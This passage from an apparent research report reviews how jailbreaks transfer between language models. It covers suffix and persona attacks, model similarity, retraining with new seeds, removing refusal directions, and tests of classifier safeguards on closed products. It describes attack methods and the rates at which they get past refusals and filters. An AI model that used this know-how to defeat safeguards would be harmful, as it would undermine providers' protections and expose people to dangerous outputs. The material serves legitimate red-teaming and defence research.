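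## Comparisons of many open-weight models: does similarity predict transfer?

The claim that jailbreaks transfer widely goes back to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). It used the internals of small open-weight models, mainly two versions of Vicuna, to build suffixes, which are strings of mostly meaningless text added to the end of a harmful request. The suffixes worked up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. Later tests found less transfer. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025; first version 2024) tried suffixes on 13 open-weight models and found no consistent transfer. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested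 more than 40 models that accept images and found that an image optimised on one hardly ever worked on another.

*Jailbreak steering generalization*, a project described on the Alignment Forum, got an attack success rate (ASR) of about 3% on Vicuna-13B with existing suffixes, compared with more than 95% in the original work. The researchers explained that they had relied too much on the claim of transfer and hadn't optimised the suffixes again for their own model and requests.

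Zou and colleagues had guessed that the GPT models were more vulnerable than Claude because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's replies, and so may have resembled the GPT models more than it resembled Claude. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) tested this kind of explanation on a larger scale in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. An earlier version appeared in 2025 as *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*.

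### Scoring the prompts

Angell and colleagues combined 313 harmful requests with 33 jailbreak strategies, including personas, appeals to authority, ciphers and suffixes, to make 10,329 prompts. They tested seven Llama models, seven Gemma models and six Qwen models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge model scored the resulting replies, about two million in total.

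A prompt's strength on a model is the mean of its ten scores, and its success is the highest of them. If nine replies are refusals that score 0 and one is a fully harmful answer that scores 1, the strength is 0.1 and the success is 1.

The distinction matters because replies to the same prompt vary widely. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from the minimum to the maximum. A prompt that works only occasionally can still fail in all ten replies.

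### Measuring how similar two models are

Two models may have hidden states of different lengths and split text into different tokens, so their hidden states can't be compared directly. Angell and colleagues instead compared which prompts had similar hidden states within each model. In a talk on the work, Angell (2026) described running about 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and recording the hidden state at the last token, at an intermediate layer. For every prompt x, the team then found the k = 100 other prompts with the closest hidden states.

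If N_A(x) and N_B(x) are the sets of nearest neighbours in models A and B, the similarity of the two models is the average overlap:

similarity(A, B) = average over x of |N_A(x) ∩ N_B(x)| / k.

A similarity of 0.28 means that, on average, 28 of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Two models with nothing in common would share about one by chance. Few of the pairs scored above 0.5.

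### Measuring transfer

The team measured transfer by how well a prompt's strength on a source model predicts its success on a target model. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

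Here is an invented example with five prompts:

| Prompt | Strength on the source | Succeeded on the target? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes |
| B | 0.6 | No |
| C | 0.5 | Yes |
| D | 0.2 | No |
| E | 0.1 | No |

Two successes and three failures make six pairs. A was stronger than all three failures, and C was stronger than D and E but not B. The source ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

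The AUROC is useful for deciding which prompts to try first, but it doesn't show how many will work. If only two of 10,000 prompts succeed on the target model, and they are the two strongest on the source model, the AUROC is 1 even though almost nothing transferred.

It can also be high for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks. Some of the 313 requests are probably milder than others, and if every model tends to answer the mild ones, strength on any model will predict success on any other. *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this. It reports three properties that correlate strongly with suffix transfer, one of which is how much the request activates the refusal direction without a suffix. Comparing different strategies on the same request would remove this effect.

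### Similar models, and some dissimilar ones

Among the 190 pairs formed by twenty models, very similar models never showed weak transfer, but dissimilar models sometimes showed strong transfer. High similarity to the target is therefore a good reason to choose a source model, though a dissimilar one may also work well.

Angell called the overall correlation loose and said similarity might be a proxy for something else. The correlation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which fits the idea that larger models come to represent text in similar ways. But only six of the 20 models are that large. They make 15 pairs, and the four pairs in which both models come from the same family could account for much of the pattern.

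Model family also complicates the comparison across the full set. The most similar models usually come from the same company, which may have trained them on the same text or the same examples of refusals, or trained one on another's output. Any of these, rather than similarity on harmless prompts, could cause two models to share weaknesses.

A sharper objection from the audience was that a Llama model would have nearly the same hidden states on harmless prompts before and after refusal training, yet would refuse harmful requests only afterwards. Angell accepted that such counterexamples exist, but argued that the result is more impressive because the correlation appears with harmless prompts alone. That's a fair point, but all 20 models had been through safety training, so the comparison provides little evidence about pairs in which only one model had.

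Persona-style jailbreaks, the kind more relevant to scenarios, rewrite a request around a character or a plausible purpose. They transferred between models far more often than ciphers did. Angell and colleagues' explanation is that models that learn from similar text represent it in similar ways. A natural-language framing that changes how one model reads a request should therefore affect others too, whereas a cipher depends more on the quirks of one model.

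A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that a small model may fail to decode a cipher at all. In one example from the talk, a model misunderstood a request with its vowels removed and gave harmless advice. A persona prompt doesn't require decoding, so it can work on a wider range of models, even if they have little in common.

It also isn't clear that all jailbreaks exploit the same weakness. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a direction from one class of jailbreak and used it to weaken other jailbreaks with quite different wording, which suggests a common mechanism. Angell thinks there may be several mechanisms, and that this could be why nobody has found a single cause. If so, two models might share the weakness that persona prompts exploit but not the one that suffixes exploit, and a single similarity score would not show the difference.

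### Why images transfer less easily than text

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) gives a related explanation for the failures with images. Models receive text as words and word fragments that have much the same meaning across models, but each model that accepts images has its own component for converting them into internal numbers. Optimising an image is therefore rather like adjusting one model's hidden states directly, and the result works on another model only if that model's hidden states are arranged in a similar way.

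In the experiments behind this, attacks on the hidden states of language models broke the model they were built on but didn't transfer. Attacks on the hidden states of image-reading models did transfer when the models' internal arrangements were similar enough. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks* also reported partial transfer between models that started from identical parameters, as long as their later training was not too different.

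*Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) reports images that carry over to other models, including the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro, so image transfer is less rare than it seemed in 2024. The difference between text and hidden states still matters for methods such as Concept2Scenario, because a written description of a scenario has meaning in GPT-5, while the corresponding direction that weakens refusal in Llama has no particular meaning there.

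### Making two models more alike

To go beyond correlation, Angell and colleagues changed how similar two models were and checked whether transfer changed too. They used distillation, which trains one model (the student) on replies written by another (the teacher). The teacher's replies were all answers to harmless instructions. The team added the student's own refusals of harmful requests to the training data, because training on harmless answers alone tends to make a model stop refusing.

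Angell and colleagues distilled larger models into smaller ones from different families, using three pairs. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 when Gemma 2 27B was distilled into Qwen2.5 14B, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Distillation within one family, such as from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a 3-billion-parameter one, hardly changed similarity. Angell and colleagues point out that smaller models in a family have often already learned from larger ones or from the same data.

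The team then took the prompts that were strong on the student and measured how often they worked on the teacher. This rate rose in all three pairs, whichever cut-off the team used for "strong". It also rose for new suffixes optimised on the student, and the gains were larger for the larger models.

This is better evidence than the comparison of 190 pairs because each student serves as its own control. The teacher and the student's size, design and original training all stay the same, so they can't explain the change. The teacher also never supplied replies to harmful requests, so the student can't have copied harmful answers from it.

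But besides changing similarity, distillation changes the student's style and may weaken or strengthen its refusals. In the talk, Angell described a well-known persona jailbreak that worked very well on Qwen2.5 7B but not on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it resisted the jailbreak much better.

The measured transfer rate can rise when the student becomes safer, even if it shares no new weakness with its teacher. Suppose 1,000 prompts are strong on the student and 300 of them work on the teacher, a rate of 30%. If the student then learns to refuse 300 of the prompts that never worked on the teacher, 700 strong prompts remain and the rate rises to 43%. The models have become more alike only in what they refuse. Counting the prompts that work on both models before and after the change would show how much of the gain came from the student's new refusals.

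An audience member asked whether the extra safety came from that particular teacher or was a side effect of further training. Angell said the evidence wasn't enough to tell. A good control would be to train the same student on harmless answers from an unrelated model, then test whether its jailbreaks transferred any better to the original teacher.

The timing also doesn't fit the theory well, because similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, but transfer didn't follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at only one layer, while a refusal depends on the whole model. In an earlier abstract of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, they wrote that raising similarity "causally increases" transfer, which they changed to "systematically increases" in the published version. The weaker wording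 seems right, given that they used three pairs and one training run for each.

### When a close relative resists

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied why attacks fail to transfer. To measure how much each part of a prompt affects a model's reading of the user's intent, they removed one token at a time and recorded how far the model's prediction changed. In one example, a suffix built on Llama-2-7B-Chat accounted for 63% of the total effect on that model but 35% on Llama-2-13B-Chat. The words that revealed the harmful purpose had more influence on the second model, which refused.

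Lin and colleagues conclude that the suffix was overfitted to the source model. They also tested swapping the suffix's two halves, which reduced its share on the source model from 63% to 40%. This shows that the suffix depends on its exact order, but not necessarily on one model's parameters, since swapping the halves of most texts would weaken their effect somewhat.

Their success rates are more informative. The table shows the share of requests that each target didn't refuse, using attacks built on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

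| Target | Optimised suffixes | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 1.4% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.7% | 67.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 85.6% |
| o1-preview | 43.3% | 72.1% |

PAIR's readable prompts carried over more evenly than the suffixes, which fits what Angell and colleagues found for personas. However, the rates overstate harm because they count any reply without a stock refusal phrase. On these five targets, replies to PAIR's prompts averaged only 1.5 to 2.4 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5.

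The suffixes almost never worked on Llama-2-13B-Chat, a larger version of the model they came from, but nearly always worked on Vicuna. Vicuna-13B is also built on Llama 2, so a shared origin can't explain the gap. Safety training is a more likely reason. Meade and colleagues found that models trained with preference optimisation, which rewards the replies that people prefer, were extremely resistant to suffixes from other models, while models trained only to imitate example replies were much more vulnerable.

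This is consistent with the finding that very similar models never showed weak transfer, because the two teams measured different things. The larger Llama could refuse almost everything and still be most likely to fail on the prompts that were strongest against the smaller one, which would give a high AUROC and a low success rate. A tester who wants to know how many attacks will work needs to consider both how similar the target is and how well it resists attacks in general.

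*JailBound* also tests whether prompts transfer better within a model family. Wu and colleagues optimised prompts on Qwen2.5-14B and tried them on other models. Averaged over the two versions of their search, the prompts succeeded 35.5% to 49.8% of the time on four smaller Qwen2.5 models and 24.0% to 50.2% on four Llama models. The Qwen models were slightly more vulnerable on average (41.2% compared with 35.4%), but their range falls within the Llama range, and some of the most vulnerable targets were versions of Vicuna and OpenChat. Wu and colleagues say their results don't show that family similarity or shared refusal weaknesses cause transfer.

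Qwen3.5-9B was also among their most vulnerable targets, but in Peng and colleagues' experiments it was the hardest of the three open-weight models to attack. How vulnerable a model looks therefore depends heavily on the attack, which is another reason not to expect one similarity score to predict every kind of transfer.

### Predicting transfer to models nobody can inspect

Angell and colleagues' measure requires access to hidden states, so a tester can't use it to choose a stand-in for a closed model. They also didn't test transfer to closed models, and the trials on closed models described earlier didn't measure similarity, so we don't know whether similarity predicts transfer to GPT-5 or Claude. The 20 open-weight models come from only three families and date from 2024, so the pattern may not hold for newer models with different safety training.

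Comparing models by what they write would not require access to their hidden states. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compares models this way to predict which jailbreaks they are susceptible to and which defences will carry over. Developing defences on a few representative models gave most of the benefit of developing one for every model. The same approach might help testers choose source models, although jailbreaks may not carry over just because defences do.

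Jailbreak transfer is easier to predict when the target is derived directly from a model that the tester can inspect. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that the internal states of an original Llama 2 chat model could be used to predict, with about 75% accuracy, which jailbreaks would work on a fine-tuned copy. The most closely related models differ only in the random choices made during training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares such models by repeating the pretraining itself.

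### Using transfer as a defence

If a jailbreak that works on a large model tends to work on a small one, a provider could try each prompt on the small model first. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) built a filter on this idea in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*. A very small "draft" model writes 20 replies to the user's prompt, and a classifier, Llama Guard 2, checks each one. The filter blocks the prompt before it reaches the large model if more than 15% of the replies (at least four of the 20) look unsafe. A refusal by the draft model also counts as a warning sign.

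Cai and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks carry over from large models to small ones by generating about 30,000 prompts against three large models and trying them on six small ones with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. Transfer was uneven, but jailbreaks often produced at least a few unsafe drafts, while harmless prompts almost never did. The filter can use this difference even when most drafts are safe. If each draft independently had a 30% chance of being unsafe, the filter would block the prompt 89% of the time. At a 10% chance, it would do so only 13% of the time.

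The better version of the filter reduced the share of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with the same classifier reading only the prompt. It rejected attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for the large model's full reply and checking that could take more than five minutes. It let through 98% of harmless prompts, the same as the classifier alone. These prompts were ordinary questions and writing tasks, so the figure doesn't measure how often the filter would block harmless requests that look dangerous.

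The reduction varied widely by attack. It was 57% for suffixes but only 7.7% for AutoDAN, an older relative of AutoDAN-Turbo that produces readable prompts. Scenarios are also readable, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to how much the filter would help against them.

The filter's success is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems. The draft model in the better version, OPT-125M, dates from 2022 and had no safety training, so it has no refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. Its unsafe drafts may just help the classifier recognise the prompt's purpose. The filter also treats a refusal as a warning, so it can catch a jailbreak that fails on the draft model. Both features are useful in a defence, but they mean the filter could work well even if large and small models shared few weaknesses.

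## What happens when the same model is trained again

A developer can train two models with the same text, design and safety training, changing only the random choices made during training. If a jailbreak doesn't carry over between two such models, a tester has little reason to expect it to carry over between models from different companies. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* tests this on 150 small models. The models mostly shared the same broad pattern of weaknesses, but the best attack on one was usually not the best on another.

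### 150 models from 25 sets of data

Training a model involves random choices, both in pretraining, the general training on text that produces a base model, and in later training, which includes safety training. A number called a seed controls these choices, so changing only the seed gives a new run of the same training.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained the base models for *DataDecide*, a study of how well small experiments predict which pretraining data is best. They prepared 25 data recipes that differ in their text sources and filtering. At the largest model size, 1 billion parameters, they completed three runs per recipe, each on 100 billion tokens. The seed set a run's initial parameters and the order of its training data.

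The jailbreak team took these 75 base models and gave each one the same further training twice, changing only the order of the examples. Each of the resulting 150 models then answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, giving about 9.6 million replies. Of the prompts, 1,212 place one of 300 harmful requests inside one of 91 fixed templates. The other 2,000 are adversarially worded requests from the public WildJailbreak set. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or not. It overcounted successful jailbreaks, but human labels on four of the models also showed that copies of one run agreed more closely than different runs did.

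### Profiles and sampling noise

A model's vulnerability profile is the set of its non-refusal rates on each prompt. If a model refuses in 5 of its 20 replies to a prompt, its rate for that prompt is 0.75. The team compared profiles by their correlation, r, which is 1 when two sets of rates rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Correlation measures whether two models have higher non-refusal rates on the same prompts and ignores the overall level, so two models would still have a correlation of 1 if one had a rate 10 percentage points higher on every prompt.

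Twenty replies give only a rough estimate of each rate. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 plain harmful requests, using 20 combinations of seed and temperature. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different decisions in different runs, so even two identical models will appear to disagree somewhat.

The team removed this noise with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

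corrected correlation = r / √(ρ_a ρ_b).

Here ρ_a and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two profiles. A profile's reliability is its expected correlation with a second profile of the same model, made from 20 new replies per prompt. To estimate it, the team split each model's replies to each prompt into two sets of ten and correlated the two half-profiles. If that correlation is h, the estimated reliability of the full profile is 2h / (1 + h).

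For the models trained on the main data recipe, reliability averaged about 0.945, which corresponds to h = 0.896. Two copies of one pretraining run had a raw correlation of 0.930. Correcting for reliability, by dividing by √(0.945 × 0.945), raises this to 0.984, so most of their apparent disagreement was noise. The same correction raises the correlation between two different runs only from 0.767 to 0.811, so most of their disagreement was real.

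One check on the method comes from 12 models whose further training the team repeated with the same seeds, changing only how they divided the computing among processors. The raw correlation between a model and its repeat averaged 0.945, as expected if the two differed only by noise, and the corrected correlation averaged 0.9999.

Noise matters far more when a tester tries each prompt only once. The same formulas then give a reliability of about 0.46, which is also the correlation we would expect between two identical models. A tester could easily conclude that the two models had different weaknesses.

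### A new run matters more than new data

| What differs between the two models | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the order of examples in the further training | 0.984 |
| The pretraining run, on the same data | 0.811 |
| The pretraining run and the data | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and new data lowered it by only another 0.032. The three averages came in the same order for all 25 data recipes. These results went against the team's prediction that changing the data would matter at least as much as changing the run.

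A profile is distinctive enough to identify the run it came from. The team took one model from each of the 75 runs and looked for the closest profile among 75 other models, also one per run. The closest profile always came from the same run. With 50 random prompts, the match was still right 98% of the time. The same method was much less accurate at identifying the data recipe of an unfamiliar run, getting 24 out of 50 right.

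Part of the 0.811 correlation arises because some templates are strong, and some requests are mild, for nearly every model. For the 1,212 template prompts, the team estimated each template's general strength and each request's difficulty, then subtracted both. After this subtraction, the correlation was still 0.946 between copies of one run, but only 0.421 between different runs.

A template's general strength therefore carries over much better than its fit with a particular request. This is a reason to pass on a list of strong scenarios without assigning each one to a particular request. Peng and colleagues did this by letting the attacker model choose from the list each time.

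The choice of data had more influence on how often a model failed to refuse. Differences between data recipes accounted for 49% of the variation in the models' average non-refusal rates, differences between pretraining runs on the same data for 32%, and the order of examples in the further training for 19%. These shares are very uncertain. The 95% interval for data runs from 12% to 70%, and with a different judge model, data accounted for 23% and the pretraining run for 49%.

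Even a comparison of overall safety can be misleading with only one model per recipe. When the team compared two recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of comparisons gave the opposite order from comparisons using all six models per recipe. A single model's average rate estimated its recipe's rate with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. Using three pretraining runs reduced this to 2.0 points.

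### The same seed doesn't give the same model

To see whether retraining from the same seed would preserve a model's weaknesses, and the red-teaming results that go with them, the team pretrained one of the base models twice more. Each rerun started with the same parameters as the original and read the data in the same order. But graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which slightly changes the rounding. In a short test, the parameters of such runs already differed after the first step. By the end of the full reruns, the parameters were about 94% as far apart as those of runs with different seeds.

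The jailbreak profiles had diverged almost as much. Models from the three same-seed runs had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for copies of one run. In separate reruns, sharing only the initial parameters or only the data order made no detectable difference. Building two models on the same finished base model is what keeps their weaknesses alike.

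Changes late in pretraining can affect refusals in ways that appear only after further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) copied one partly trained model and trained each copy on a different final 500 million tokens, about 1% of its training up to then. One copy ended on ordinary web text and another on text about harmful requests and how to correct unsafe replies. After identical fine-tuning, the two refused harmful requests about equally often. Both then went through the same preference training, which lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web-text copy and 24.0 points in the safety-text copy.

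These were plain requests, not jailbreaks. The effect nearly vanished when the final text made up a much smaller share of the training. Still, two models that look equally safe at one stage can differ after the next stage, even if both then get the same training.

### Changing the safety examples

All 150 models had learned to refuse from the same examples. To see whether the results depended on these examples, the jailbreak team replaced them with an equal number from other public collections. This changed 110,800 of the 866,138 fine-tuning examples and nothing else. With the new examples, the correlation was 0.966 between copies of one run and 0.788 between different runs. The gap of 0.178 was almost the same as before.

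However, two models built on the same base model, one with the old safety examples and one with the new, had a correlation of only 0.558, when the team had predicted more than 0.811. Changing the safety examples therefore altered the profile more than repeating all of pretraining did. Companies that update a model's safety training without pretraining it again may change which jailbreaks work by more than the shared base model would suggest.

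Most of the change came from the WildJailbreak prompts, where the correlation between models trained on the old and new safety examples was 0.390. The old examples included similar prompts from the same source. On the 91 templates, the correlation was 0.821, slightly higher than the 0.773 for different runs that shared the old safety examples. The templates are closer to scenarios, so this is fairly encouraging for a scenario prior, but it comes from a single data recipe and one replacement set.

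A template can also keep its rank while working much less often. On the main data recipe, the new safety examples cut the average non-refusal rate across all jailbreak prompts from 49% to 25%, as scored by the judge.

### What survives a new pretraining run

The next table shows how well a tester's findings on one model held for a second model with the same pretraining data and the same safety examples.

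| Finding on the first model | Copy of the same run | New pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| The best of the 91 templates is still the best | 67% | 27% |
| A lead of 10 to 20 points between two templates reverses | 2.2% | 25.3% |
| A lead of more than 20 points reverses | 0.05% | 8.9% |
| A prompt that works at least 90% of the time still does | 75.0% | 60.9% |

Suppose one attack template succeeds 60% of the time and another 45%. The first template would almost certainly still do better on a copy of the same training run, but on a new run there is about a one in four chance that the second would do better. Showing that one attack is stronger than another therefore requires either a large lead or tests on more than one run.

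The previous best template has a 27% chance of being the best again, which still makes it a far better guess than a template picked at random, which would have about a 1% chance of being the best of 91.

A prompt can drop below the 90% mark and still usually work, since a fall from 92% to 88% is enough. Only about 0.2% of comparisons had a prompt that worked at least 90% of the time on one training run and at most 10% on another. The tenth of prompts that worked best on each model worked 93% as often on a different run. The team chose these prompts using half of the first model's replies and scored the model on the other half, so that lucky draws would not inflate its score.

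However, only 0.4% of prompts worked at least 90% of the time on all 150 models. The figure is this low partly because a prompt had to work on so many models, but it suggests that a tester shouldn't expect to find a few prompts that will work on every new version.

### Why the winner changes when the ranking doesn't

A rank correlation compares only the order of items, not the distances between them. For the 91 templates, the average rank correlation after noise correction was 0.980 between copies of one run and 0.741 between different runs on the same data. The order may seem surprisingly stable, given that the top-ranked template changes in almost three-quarters of cases.

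Two rankings can correlate strongly and still have different winners, because the correlation depends on all 91 positions, while first place depends only on the gaps at the top, which may be small. Much of the correlation comes from the difference between strong and weak templates. Each template's success rate is also based on just 5 to 24 prompts, so a few prompts can decide first place. An invented example with six templates shows how a strong correlation and a change of winner can occur together.

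| Template | Success on the first run | Success on the second run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% |
| B | 85% | 90% |
| C | 80% | 65% |
| D | 60% | 75% |
| E | 40% | 45% |
| F | 20% | 20% |

The rank correlation is 0.71, close to the measured value, but A falls from first place to third. A tester who carries over only A gets a 70% success rate on the second run, when the best scenario would have given 90%. Carrying over A, B and C is enough to find that scenario, and the tester loses nothing by dropping E and F.

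A scenario prior should therefore contain several strong scenarios, not just the top-ranked one. In the earlier example with 50 candidates and 20 queries, a ranking only had to place the working scenario in the first 20, which it can often do even if it is wrong about first place. The tester can then use a few queries to re-rank the leading scenarios on the new model.

It is harder to say how long the list should be. The team doesn't report how often the new winner was already among the old top five or ten, which would be the most useful figure. They have released the judge's label for every prompt, so others could calculate it.

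### Refusal directions in retrained models

The team also looked for the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described, in 12 models from the main data recipe. The directions were nearly the same in copies of one run, with an average cosine similarity of 0.947, but unrelated across different runs, where the average was −0.021. A direction found by white-box search therefore can't simply be reused, even on a retrained version of the same model.

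The refusal direction carries over from one model to another if it is first rotated to match. The team ran the same instructions through two models and worked out a rotation that lined up their hidden states. They then rotated one model's refusal direction and removed it from the other model. On average, this produced 90% of the increase in non-refusal on plain harmful requests that came from removing the model's own direction. Removing the direction without rotating it had almost no effect.

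Another experiment tested whether the strength of refusal explains why different runs are vulnerable to different jailbreaks. For each prompt, the team measured how far one model's hidden state lay along its refusal direction. They then edited a model from another run to have the same value on that prompt, relative to its own usual range, and generated its reply. Across 12 pairings, the edit made the two models' vulnerability profiles more similar, closing 49% of the gap between the similarity of different runs and that of copies. Using values from the wrong prompts made the profiles less similar.

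This is better causal evidence than Peng and colleagues had for their refusal score, because the team changed the internal value on real jailbreak prompts and checked the replies. It supports using such a score to look for scenarios in which models stop refusing. But about half of the difference between runs remains unexplained, and the experiment covered only one data recipe.

### How far the results reach

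All the models have at most 1 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots. The gap between copies and new runs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. It might shrink further in larger models, but three small sizes on one data recipe are not enough to tell. Testing larger models would take much more computing time. Each 1-billion-parameter rerun took about 745 hours of graphics-processor time, while an earlier project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models needed about 15,000 hours for each.

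The models also belong to one family, with the same basic design and the same method of further training, and they were fairly easy to jailbreak. After correcting for the judge's errors, the team estimated that 28% of replies to the jailbreak prompts were not refusals. In a model that refuses nearly everything, most templates would have success rates close to zero, so their ranking might be less stable.

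The most important limit for scenario priors is that every prompt was a fixed text, and no attacker model read the replies or tried new wording. Scenarios could be more stable than these templates, because an adaptive attack such as PAIR can reword a prompt that fails. The team has released the models, so other researchers could test this by having an adaptive attacker try the same list of scenarios on several of them and comparing which scenarios succeed.

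## Tests of deployed systems and their safeguards

Users access a closed model through a larger product. One filter may read the prompt before the model does, another may read the reply as the model writes it, and a monitor may check the model's reasoning or internal states. Any of these can stop an exchange that the model would have completed. A scenario found on an open-weight model could therefore stop a closed model from refusing and still have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero.

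Suppose a scenario gets a model to answer 40% of harmful requests, and the provider's filters stop 90% of those answers. The tester sees an ASR of 4%, the same as if there were no filters and the model refused 96% of the requests. If a better scenario raises the share the model answers to 80%, the ASR rises only to 8%, a difference that a tester with 100 requests could easily attribute to chance.

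### How much the filters stop

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measured part of this in July 2026. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent four closed products 360 plainly worded requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, ten times each. They recorded how often the provider rejected a request before the model wrote anything. The table averages the results from their two sets of requests.

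| Product | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 39% | 82% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 90% | 11% | 8% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Fable 5's filters stopped every plain request before the model could refuse. If a scenario fails on Fable 5 in one of these domains, the tester may learn nothing about the model's own refusals without a log of which component stopped the exchange. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters let through nearly all the plain chemical requests, so a failure there is more likely to come from the model, though an output filter could also be responsible.

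These rates are for plain requests, and a scenario may change how often the first filter flags a request. They also cover only the most dangerous subjects, where providers have put most of their effort. The same uncertainty still applies to Peng and colleagues' trials on closed models, whose success rates measure whole products.

### Inside a safeguard layer

Anthropic trains its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, on synthetic examples based on a written set of rules, or constitution. In the original system, one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the reply without access to the prompt. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through harmless text, or by having the model answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the prompt.

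Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier". It reads the prompt, then checks the reply alongside the prompt, in batches, as the model writes it. Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system and two in 226,000 against the new one. That is about half the rate, but the vulnerability counts are small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, chance would favour the new one by at least this much about a quarter of the time.

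The exchange classifier also took about 50% more compute to run, so the team added a classifier that uses less compute in front of it. This first stage screens all traffic and passes on only what looks suspicious. It can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

The first stage of the final system is a linear probe trained to detect harmful content, the same kind of simple classifier that Peng and colleagues used for their refusal score. It reads internal states that the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original, and needed less than a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation. In 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a jailbreak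 that made the system answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports an automated attack that got past both Anthropic's classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier. It describes the models' own refusals as much easier to overcome.

A search such as Concept2Scenario selects only for weak refusals. A scenario leaves the request itself unchanged, so a classifier that checks the whole exchange may detect the request even when the scenario gets the model to answer. Attacks on classifiers more often disguise the text, which can make the answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Success on an open-weight model without filters is therefore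 a poor guide to success on a product that has them.

### 1,500 combinations of known techniques

FAR.AI's main test tried one large collection of attacks on all four products. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums:

- 23 ways to carry the request, such as role play or a document with gaps to fill;
- 21 additions, such as a persona or a false claim of authority;
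- 17 transformations, such as encoding the text or turning it into an image;
- 6 fixed follow-up messages.

Many of the first group are scenarios as this report uses the term. The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from techniques that tend to work in practice. Both sets covered the 23 ways of carrying a request about evenly.

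A combination had to pass two smaller tests before the team tried it on all 72 requests in a domain. They called it universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of the five domains.

| Product | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
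| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Plain requests almost never worked, even with ten tries each. Grok answered 15 of the 360, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol one each, and Fable 5 none. Nearly all the success on Grok and Gemini therefore came from the attacks. The security company F5 (2026) also ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last that August.

The costs are more useful for comparing products than as actual prices, because they assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools and depend on the method of calculation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the public announcement, gives $24 for Grok in the cyber domain. Timm and colleagues estimate $206 using a stricter method that includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable and discounts near-duplicates. Their ranking of the products was the same under every setting they tried.

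Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random draws means, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 0.3% of the combinations are universal jailbreaks. In a space of 100 million combinations, as many as 300,000 could still be undiscovered.

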